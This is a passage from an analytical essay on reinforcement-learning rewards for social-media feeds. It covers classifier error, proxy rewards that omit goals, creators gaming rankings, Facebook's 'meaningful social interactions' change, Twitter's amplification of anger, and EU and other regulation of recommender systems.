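| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The noisiest classifier produces the highest score but picks the least valuable post, so a team that watched only the reward would conclude that this classifier had given it the best feed. The problem is milder for a whole feed than for a single post, but remains. When the classifier's error has a standard deviation of 1, the top 35 of 1,000 posts score about 3.1 on average but are worth about 1.6.

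Uneven errors make this worse. Suppose half of the posts are in a language that the classifier handles badly, with an error of 2, while the error for the other half is 1. The top-scoring post will nearly always come from the badly scored half and be worth about 1.4, although the top-scoring post in the other half is worth about 2.1. Designers can correct for this by dividing each score by 1 + σ², where σ is the error for that language, so they would divide by 5 in the first language and by 2 in the second. People have to check a sample of posts in each language to estimate σ.

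With normally distributed errors, the winning post's true value still rises as the pool of candidates grows, but more slowly than its score. Rare, large errors can make a larger pool produce a worse winner. If the classifier misreads one post in 1,000 and adds 10 points to its score, the winner from a pool of 100 posts has a true value of about 1.6 on average, but the winner from a pool of 1,000 averages only about 1.0, because the larger pool usually contains a misread post.

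Reinforcement learning adds to the risk when a classifier's errors follow a pattern. If a hostility classifier misses sarcasm, a policy rewarded for engagement and low hostility scores can learn to rank sarcastic attacks highly in every feed, because they earn engagement without a penalty. It can do this without recognising sarcasm, by using some feature of the posts that correlates with the missing penalty.

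### When the reward leaves out a goal

Even a perfectly measured reward can do harm if it is incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about this, using a model in which people care about several attributes of the world and more of each is better. Because resources such as users' attention are limited, the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely. The designers give the system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system raises that proxy as far as it can.

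The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows how such a system changes from an invented starting point where revenue and engagement quality are low and diversity and well-being are high.

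| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Training on the proxy helps at first, because the attributes it neglects are plentiful and the two it measures are scarce. After the third row, further training does harm. The last gain in the proxy, from 14 to 14.1, lowers total value by nearly two points. A team that stopped early would lose very little reward.

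The loss stops at zero here because the limit uses squares, so a negative value would also use up resources. The theorem also covers worse cases. Suppose two attributes, a and b, are limited by eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2 and the total value is a + b, which is highest at a = b = 0. A system that counts only a can raise it to at most 0.69, however low it pushes b. Lowering b to −1 raises a to 0.49 and reduces the total to −0.51. Lowering b further to −5 adds only 0.20 to a and reduces the total to −4.3. The total has no lower limit unless b has one.

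The full theorem concerns the set of feasible states whose value is at least some level u. If this set is compact for every u, which means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, then fully optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings total value down to u or lower, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for some proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to meet the compactness condition.

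Several of the assumptions fit a real feed only loosely. The theorem describes the outcome once the optimizer has pushed the proxy as far as it will go, and gives no estimate of how soon the harm begins. A platform that limits how far a new policy may depart from the old one, as Tabibian and colleagues do, may never reach the harmful stage. There is also a limit to how much a feed can harm one attribute, since people can stop using the platform. Finally, the theorem assumes that improving one thing eventually requires making another worse, but a poorly tuned ranker may have room to improve on several goals at once.

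The theorem is still useful because it holds even without measurement error or bad intentions. Adding one social score to an engagement reward protects only what that score measures. For example, if the reward counts only engagement and low hostility, training may produce a policy that reduces accuracy and variety.

A related mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a small model that even a slight reward for the step can spoil the result. Suppose a conversation that brings two friends closer is worth 100 points but can happen only once in 50 visits, while each comment leading up to it earns 5 points. A policy that brings friends closer averages about 2 points a visit, plus a little for the comments. A policy that keeps people commenting without end averages 5 points a visit, so it scores higher even though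 a comment is worth only a twentieth of the goal.

### How people who post respond

The calculations so far treat the supply of posts as fixed, but publishers, politicians and ordinary users see which posts do well and adjust what they post.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies how a platform should weight different engagement signals. It describes each signal by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more often users give the signal to posts they value than to posts they don't. A click, for example, is less value-faithful than a like. Variance is the noise in the platform's prediction of the signal. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for people who post to produce the signal artificially.

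If nobody games the system, the best weights for users are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose a comment has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1. The comment gets a weight of 0.2 and the like gets 0.4, so the like counts twice as much even though it is less faithful. This is the same correction for noise as in the example of the two languages, applied to signals instead of posts.

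The model then adds two producers who compete for one user's attention and can put effort into raising any signal. In equilibrium both put in the same effort, since raising a signal is equally hard for both and each gains as much from first place as the other loses. Their efforts cancel out, and the better post comes first as often as before. The best weights for users therefore do not depend on how easy a signal is to manipulate. The producers lose, because they spend effort only to keep up with each other, and they would be better off if the platform favoured signals that are hard to fake.

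This conclusion assumes that manipulation does not change the post's value to the reader. Milli, Pierson and Garg note that the conclusion would fail if the effort improved the post. It would also fail if the effort made the post worse, for example if a party attacked its opponents to attract comments. If both parties did this, their efforts would still cancel out in the ranking, but users would read two attacks instead of none.

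The researchers tested their formula on data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They measured value by "love" reactions, calculated weights from one month of 2017, and used them to rank the next month's links. Their weights produced more total value than weights based on faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights for the six reactions. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources, although the researchers had not designed the formula to achieve either. Because the test used past data and gave everyone the same ranking, it could not show how publishers would have responded to the new weights.

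Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, assume instead that gaming makes a post worse for the reader. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, q, and how many tricks to use, g. In their simplest example,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg, with γ below 1

value to the user = q − g/t + α

where γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The user skips any post whose value is below zero.

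Tricks take less effort than quality, so creators use as many as users will tolerate. But each additional trick needs enough quality alongside it to keep users from leaving. Quality and tricks therefore increase together, and the best posts tend to have the most sensational headlines.

Surprisingly, this means that making tricks harder can lower quality. Take α = 0 and t = 1, so that users accept a post only if it has at least as much quality as trickery. A creator willing to put in 1 unit of effort will choose equal amounts of each, and can reach q = 1 / (1 + γ). If tricks take no effort, quality is 1. If a unit of trickery takes half as much effort as a unit of quality, quality falls to 0.67, because creators still have to use tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality.

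Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing a platform's ranking formula may improve quality by making the formula easier to game. X released its weights in August 2026, but the argument does not justify a confident forecast of the effect. The result assumes that all users have the same tolerance for tricks. When tolerance varies widely, quality in the model can almost disappear even if tricks take no effort, because each creator targets one narrow group. The model also counts only the reader's own satisfaction, so an insult that its readers enjoy would count as quality, whatever its effect on the people it insults.

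The same variety of users weakens the commercial case for ranking by engagement. When there are many well-separated types of user, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, once creators have adjusted. This never happens with identical users in the simple example, but competition for engagement drives the value of posts down towards the point where those users would leave. If even a post made with no effort has some value to them, they would be better off with random recommendations.

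The evidence from real posts is weaker than the theory. In a dataset of tweets from ranked feeds, angrier tweets tended to have more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13. The researchers treat anger as a way to game the reward and likes as the measure of quality. But people may like a tweet because it is angry, in which case the correlation would not be evidence about quality.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

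A well-known case of a social goal going wrong in a feed began in January 2018, when Facebook changed the purpose of its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with others, and he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

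*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, describes a second motive for the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. MSI was meant to reverse the decline.

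Facebook's staff scored interactions on a points scale:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or reply to an event | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before the new measure, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept users engaged, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. All five emoji counted the same, so a violent image with many "angry" reactions could get an extra boost, according to a report carried by Canal Meio.

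To help choose its weights, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers for friends reflect this finding, but the points scale still gave a comment 30 times the value of a like.

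This change adjusted weights without using reinforcement learning. People set the points, and engineers reorganised the feed to encourage more of the interactions that earned them. A reinforcement learner trained on the same points would also have been rewarded for favouring arguments, and could have searched for them more thoroughly.

### What publishers, parties and Facebook's own staff reported

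By the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, was complaining to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. He cited a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments criticised BuzzFeed or came from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care reached few people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or do poorly.

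Political parties told Facebook's researchers something similar. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to suit the platform.

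Facebook's own data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new ranking favoured. In surveys in summer 2018, many users felt their feeds had become worse. The new ranking also had benefits, since people found posts from close contacts more trustworthy and meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. The change mostly worked by the company's commercial measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and daily user numbers mostly improved.

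Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, which gave Peretti a reason to attack the change. Parties that run negative campaigns have an obvious interest in blaming someone else. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise covers the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of it. Facebook's own tests are better evidence of cause and effect. The new ranking boosted posts that were predicted to set off long chains of reshares and comments. In early tests, lowering this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content.

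At least two of the three causes contributed here. The points did not measure the tone of a conversation, so the ranking could gain comments at the expense of civility, as we would expect from the theorem on omitted goals. Parties and publishers then adapted by producing more of what earned comments. Classifier errors seem to have mattered less, because the system identified comments correctly. The mistake was to treat every comment as a sign of a meaningful interaction.

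Facebook reduced the boost for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix to other posts. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. In August 2021, the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content.

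Facebook had also lowered the value of emoji reactions. By September 2020, an emoji was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. Facebook eventually cut the "angry" reaction to zero, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post on the *Washington Post* report, notes that this had no effect on engagement.

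Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rejected the broader charge, saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had tested several versions and done significant research before the launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. Both sides could be right, because a ranking change can make political posts more hostile without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

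### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), later published in *PNAS Nexus*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter users saw with what they would have seen in another feed, a comparison missing from Facebook's documents. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet without being told which feed it came from.

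The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards those opponents | | −0.17 |
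| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All of these results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Twitter's formula at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, but not anger. The amplification was a side effect of favouring tweets that people were likely to respond to. Users also preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the ranking selected.

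The comparison may understate the effect of ranking because ranking also influences the chronological feed. The ranked feed affects whom users follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found, and people who post may already have learned to write angrier tweets. However, the study recorded readers' immediate reactions to single tweets, and those feelings may not have lasted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole.

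Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed. For each user, they gave each of about 20 tweets a score of 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted to see tweets like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

Nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, and the feed contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. If a platform rewarded a policy for matching users' stated preferences and measured success by total hostility, it would see an improvement while users kept reading the attacks most likely to make them dislike the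 other party.

A small change to the method avoided this. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets that were not hostile to political opponents, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side. This was a simulation on about 20 tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking. A platform could choose from far more tweets, which might include civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

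### How the most active users pull a ranking towards extremes

Such amplification may occur because some users send many more signals than others. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026, first circulated in 2025), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built this idea into a simple model and tested it with people.

In the model, users arrive one at a time and see a ranked list of ten news articles, which range from extreme left to extreme right. Each user clicks on one article and may also "highlight" it, which represents liking or sharing. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. The setting λ controls personalization. When λ is 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when it is 1, left, centre and right users each see a ranking based only on their own group's clicks and highlights.

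In an initial test, 432 people saw lists of articles in random order. They clicked slightly more often on articles near the top and preferred articles that matched their own views. After clicking, about half of those with extreme views highlighted the article, compared with 30 to 40% of moderates and centrists. When η is 100, a hundred clicks from users who highlight half the time add 5,100 points, while a hundred clicks from users who highlight 35% of the time add 3,600. Each user with extreme views then has about 1.4 times as much influence on the ranking as a moderate or centrist, whereas all users have the same influence when η is 0.

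In the main experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants. Some lists had neither personalization nor a reward for highlights, and others had both at full strength. With both, left- and right-leaning users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. For right-leaning users, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2, while centrist ones fell from 2.4 to 5.5.

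The experiment changed both settings together, so it cannot show which one caused the shift. In the simulations, each setting raised extremism and polarization by itself, and personalization had the stronger effect. The results also varied by topic. The rise in extremism was not significant for climate change, and polarization did not rise for gender policies. Each combination of topic and setting had only three lists, too few for a test that treats each list as one observation, but the pattern held when clicks were grouped into blocks of 10 to 50.

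"Extremism" here refers to the news people clicked on, not their opinions. Participants also had to choose one of ten labelled articles about the same event, which is unlike scrolling through a feed. But the mechanism requires only that people with strong views respond more often and that the ranking counts responses. A reinforcement learning policy trained on likes and shares would learn from the same lopsided signals. Giving each user equal total influence, however often they respond, would remove part of the effect.

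### Which defences address which problem

The usual defences against gaming work on different parts of the problem, and some can make matters worse if the designers misjudge the cause.

| Defence | Classifier errors | Goals left out of the reward | Adaptation by people who post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the policy with the same reward | Can make them worse | Can make the loss worse | Favours whatever trick works now |
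| Retraining the classifier on new examples | Helps if they include top-ranked posts | No help | Helps until people find another trick |
| Several classifiers | Helps if their errors differ | Helps only if they measure different goals | Helps if a post has to pass all of them |
| Caps on reach | Limits the damage from each post | Little help | Lowers the payoff, but invites copies |
| Audits | Measures the errors that matter | Can reveal what is missing | Shows a trend, but seldom its cause |

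**Frequent retraining** has different effects depending on what is retrained. If a platform retrains only the ranking policy, the policy gets better at exploiting an unchanged reward. Retraining the classifier on recent posts can catch new tricks, much as Meta's daily retraining let its system switch to other measures after scrapers learned to get past a warning. But Milli, Pierson and Garg caution that regular updates are not always the best response to strategic behaviour.

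Only changing the reward deals with omitted goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular changes can guarantee improvement if the designers always reward the attributes that matter most at the time, and if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. In the four-attribute example, the designers would reward revenue and engagement quality at first and stop once all four attributes had reached 5, where total value is highest. If training overshot that point, they would switch the reward to diversity and well-being. The designers need to know how the neglected attributes are doing, but they don't need to score every post. A survey every few months could be enough, provided the policy cannot do much damage between surveys.

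**Averaging several classifiers** makes the ranking less likely to select posts because of scoring errors. With four classifiers whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the winner of 1,000 posts is worth 2.9, compared with 2.3 for one classifier. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner is worth 2.5, and adding more classifiers can't raise that above about 2.6. Classifiers trained on the same labelled comments are likely to share mistakes, including the dialect biases that affect many of them, so adding a second source of judgements helps more than adding a second model.

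How easily people can game the ranking also depends on how the platform combines the scores. If a trick adds 8 points to one of four scores, the average rises by 2, which may be enough to outrank other posts. The lowest score rises only if the trick raised that one. Ranking by the lowest score is therefore harder to game, but it also holds back good posts that a single classifier wrongly scores low.

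**Caps on reach** limit how many people a bad score affects, though they do not correct the score. If a misjudged post would have reached two million users and the platform holds it at 10,000 views until someone checks it, exposure falls by 99.5%. The cap also delays urgent and accurate posts, and it gives people a reason to publish the same post from 200 accounts, which together could reach the original two million. It does little about a goal that the reward omits. If a feed fills with thousands of slightly more hostile posts, none popular enough to reach the cap, the platform would need a limit on the whole feed.

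**Audits** have to examine the posts that the policy favours. In the example with an error of 1, a random sample of posts would show an average error of zero, while the winning posts are overrated by 2.3 points. If reviewers could judge true value accurately, they could estimate this overrating to within about 0.2 points from 100 winners, each from a separate pool. Auditors can also check things the reward leaves out, as Facebook did when it surveyed users about the quality of their feeds.

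Adaptation is the hardest to audit, because even a holdout group reads posts written for the new ranking. A platform could give different producers different weights and compare what they write, but such tests interfere with the ordinary tests on users. Milli, Pierson and Garg suggest tracking the quality of the sources that a ranking favours, since they reason that rewarding poor sources probably encourages more poor material. An audit also helps only if someone acts on it. Facebook's surveys showed the decline in quality within months of the 2018 change, but the company did not reduce the boost for reshared political and health posts until the spring of 2020.

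## Who decides how much engagement to give up?

Training can find the best policy for a given weight or limit, but someone has to choose that weight or limit. In the example with three policies, a modest change in w determined whether the platform gave up 40% of its engagement. Logged data cannot settle which weight is right, because they record what users did, and the disagreement is about how much engagement to give up for a less harmful feed.

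Companies, users and governments all have some say in how much engagement to give up. They can change the reward, limit what the ranking policy may show, or let users opt out of the ranked feed.

### What companies disclose and what they gain

The company decides unless someone else intervenes, and outsiders seldom see how. X published its weights in August 2026, but the public learned how many points Facebook gave comments and reshares only from leaked documents. From X's weights, outsiders can tell that a reply counts about ten times as much as a like, but not how the feed would have changed at other settings. To judge the weights, they would need to see engagement and the social score at several settings. Pinterest's engineers published a comparison like this for saves and related views, and a platform could do the same for a social score.

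Companies also report their successes as increases in use. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*, Meta told investors in July 2026 that its largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Sessions count visits, so this is a small rise in visits, not the sharp increase in time spent that TechSpot describes. It still matters to Meta, because if a social goal reduced sessions by 1%, the company would need almost seven such updates to make up the loss.

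Meta also said that it now uses its Muse language models to classify posts by topic and tone. A ranking system could use such labels to compute a social score as easily as to predict engagement, so the technical obstacle to adding a social score is probably shrinking faster than the commercial one.

Some social improvements eventually recover the engagement they lose, as Facebook's quality scores seem to have done over two years, so companies have their own reasons to adopt them. The decision is harder when engagement falls permanently and the benefit goes to people outside the feed. A platform that accepts such a loss alone may also lose users to rivals, which is an argument for rules that bind all platforms.

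### Feeds built from users' own instructions

Users could also set the balance themselves. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a feed on the social network Bluesky from a written description. A user might ask for new research on quantum computing and no outrage. The language model GPT-4o turns the request into suggested accounts, searches and existing feeds. It also writes statements of what to include and what to limit. The user can edit all of these.

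The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against these statements. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts the user wants less often get 1 or 2, and the system removes any post that scores 0. It ranks the rest with a weighted Borda count, which gives each post points for its place in separate lists ordered by relevance, recency and popularity.

Users choose among four presets for how much relevance, popularity and recency count, but the researchers still make some of the value judgements because they wrote the popularity formula, which counts a repost as three likes and a reply as two. The choice of weights can change which post a user sees first. Suppose 100 posts are ranked separately by relevance and popularity, and first place in each ranking earns 100 points, second place 99, and so on. Post X comes 1st for relevance and 80th for popularity, while post Y comes 30th and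 2nd. Leaving recency aside, a user who weights relevance at 0.8 and popularity at 0.2 sees X first, with 84.2 points against 76.6. With equal weights, Y comes first, with 85 points against 60.5.

In the summer of 2025, fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. For 15 of those feeds, they asked to filter out or reduce something, often hostile or political posts. Several felt freer because a like no longer counted as a request for more posts like it. One said that on other platforms, lingering on a post he wasn't interested in could reshape his whole feed. But others thought they already controlled their ordinary feeds well by being careful about what they clicked.

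Maintaining a feed took work. Four participants put in a lot of effort and thought it worthwhile, while five made a few edits and stopped. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built a new one. The system also made mistakes. Annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with the users' instructions and rated 70% as relevant or better, but they judged that the system should have excluded 7%, or three or four posts in a feed of 50.

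All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no control group, so it shows what motivated people can do with such a tool rather than what most users would do. The study also did not use reinforcement learning, but a platform could use the same scores as a reward, with each user's weights instead of the company's.

That reward would serve the user's wishes, which may differ from a social objective. One participant asked for trustworthy, neutral sources but ruled out conservative outlets. Another felt uneasy about writing such rules because they made an echo chamber explicit. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed kept attacks on the other side and dropped tweets from political opponents. User control protects people from feeds they dislike, but not from being ridiculed in other users' feeds.

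### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

The large platforms have begun to accept written instructions too. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes controls that Meta announced for Facebook on 13 October 2026. Users can describe their interests or complain about a recommendation in their own words, and Meta says the feed can change within the same session. Meta also says it combines these instructions with existing signals, so they do not replace what the system has learned from users' behaviour.

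A user's requests can conflict with their viewing behavior. Suppose a user asks for no more disaster videos, and the system subtracts 20 points from the topic's score but adds 1 point for each disaster video the user watches to the end. If one such video still gets through each day and the user finishes it, the added points cancel out the request after 20 days. The user may have watched out of fear or to check whether the report was true, and the system can't reliably distinguish these reasons from watch time alone.

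A platform could treat the same instruction as a constraint instead of a weight. The policy then couldn't recommend disaster videos until the user lifted the ban or it expired, however much watch time those videos would generate. The choice matters more with reinforcement learning, because a policy that keeps exploring will keep testing whether the topic still engages the user unless a constraint prevents it.

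Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" could adapt to the user's behaviour. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to know what will replace it. Existing controls offer less. TikTok says its topic settings do not eliminate a subject, and Instagram's reset clears the old recommendations, but the app immediately starts learning from behaviour again.

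Strict limits can block useful posts, because topics overlap and classifiers make mistakes. A ban on disaster videos, for example, might hide a flood warning for the user's town. Trattner argues that the platform should show users how it interpreted their request and let them correct it. He also accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

### The duty to assess and reduce risk

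The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, puts part of the burden on the largest platforms, which have to examine the systemic risks their services create, including risks to users' mental health. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two main provisions. Article 34 requires platforms to assess these risks diligently, including whether and how the design of their recommender systems influences them. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures tailored to the specific risks.

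These articles limit the ranking policy but don't set a numerical threshold. The platform proposes how much risk to accept, and the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, can reject the proposal. In terms of constrained training, the company chooses c and has to defend it to the Commission.

The European Commission has applied these duties to TikTok. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it, and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok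 called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Computer Weekly reported.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* followed on 6 November and dealt with the ranking itself. It describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more and more of them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed do not reduce repetition enough, and that the "not interested" button may achieve little because the system gives more weight to viewing time. It wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

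Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying the case was "addressing a business model". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". Neither the February nor the November findings are final. In late November, Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reported that TikTok could still examine the file, reply in writing and offer changes to avoid a penalty. If the final decision goes against TikTok, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

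### What the Commission's remedy would do to the reward

The request to drop viewing time is unusual because it would directly change the reward. It would also make training harder, because a reward based only on likes and comments would be zero for about 98% of videos in the Kuaishou dataset. Explicit complaints are even rarer, so a platform that relied on them would have to weight each one heavily or predict how users would have answered.

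Removing one engagement signal also leaves the others in place. The Commission's account of the rabbit hole includes likes as well as viewing time, so a teenager who likes weight-loss videos could still receive more of them if viewing time were removed. YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 partly because ranking by clicks had favoured misleading headlines. A regulator that bans one signal therefore needs to check what the platform uses instead.

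The alternative is to leave the reward alone and limit repetition. TikTok says it already does this with "dispersion" models, which avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that may cause problems when watched in quantity. Isola points out that TikTok does not disclose in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it tolerates. If the limit were two such videos in every ten, someone who watched 200 videos a day could still see 40 of them, so a platform would also need to limit the daily or weekly total.

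TikTok's evidence that its measures work has a similar gap. The company rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule, so the number of removals cannot show whether users still receive repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok also gives a single rating to a broad category that includes overuse and social comparison. It would be better to count how often, and for how long, individual users receive harmful sequences. The company could also use this count as a constraint in training.

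Whether the law changes the company's choice depends on how likely a fine is. Suppose complying would cost TikTok 1% of its revenue every year. A certain fine of 6% would equal six years of that cost, but if TikTok put the chance of the fine at one in six, the expected penalty would equal only one year's cost. According to a Politico count reported by Infobae, the Commission has accused TikTok of breaches five times and has not yet fined it. TikTok closed one of those cases, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments.

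Meta faces a similar choice. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* describes a December 2026 settlement of a case about reporting tools. A separate inquiry into whether Instagram and Facebook are addictive, which covers personalised recommendations, continues, and Meta disputes the allegations. Two-click reporting reduces engagement only slightly, so the settlement is weak evidence of what Meta would concede on recommendations.

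### Letting users leave

Some governments have chosen a simpler rule that lets users opt out of the ranking policy without changing the policy itself. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. In 2026, Australia's parliament approved a law that will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds starting a year after its approval, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The government's "my feed, my way" plan centres on posts from friends, family and pages the user follows. The law also makes platforms responsible for protecting people under 18 from bullying, pornography and some other harmful content, which limits what their ranking policies may show.

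In the United States, a lawsuit led to a similar option. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general that it had failed to protect teenagers. TechCentral.ie reports a sum of nearly $16.7 billion. From December, American users aged 13 to 17 can choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, but the teenager can still open the ranked feed.

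Few people seem likely to use such options. A Commission official told Politico that 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could. The two figures cover different people, and some TikTok users may not know the option exists, but the hundredfold gap suggests that far fewer people will use such an option than say they would.

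The number of users who opt out also determines how much pressure an opt-out puts on the company. El Malki and colleagues cite a group of users that Twitter kept on a chronological feed, who saw about 38% fewer posts a day in 2021. If a fifth of a platform's users left the ranked feed and their views fell by as much, total views would drop by 7.6%. If 0.2% left, total views would drop by 0.08%, about half the percentage gain that Meta reported from its Reels update, though Meta's figure was for sessions, not views.

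A user who opts out of the ranked feed also loses the effect of any social score used to rank it. If that feed pushed hostile posts down, the user will now see all the hostile posts from the accounts they follow. The ranked feed's average harm may also fall only because the people it harmed most have left it, as can happen when hostile users quit a platform.

The measures differ most in what they do for someone who never changes a setting.

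| Measure | Where it acts | Effect on users who change no settings |
|---|---|---|
| Company adjusts its weights | Reward | Their feed changes |
| Bonsai | Replaces the ranking score, with exclusions as limits | None |
| Written instructions on Facebook | Add a signal to the ranking | None |
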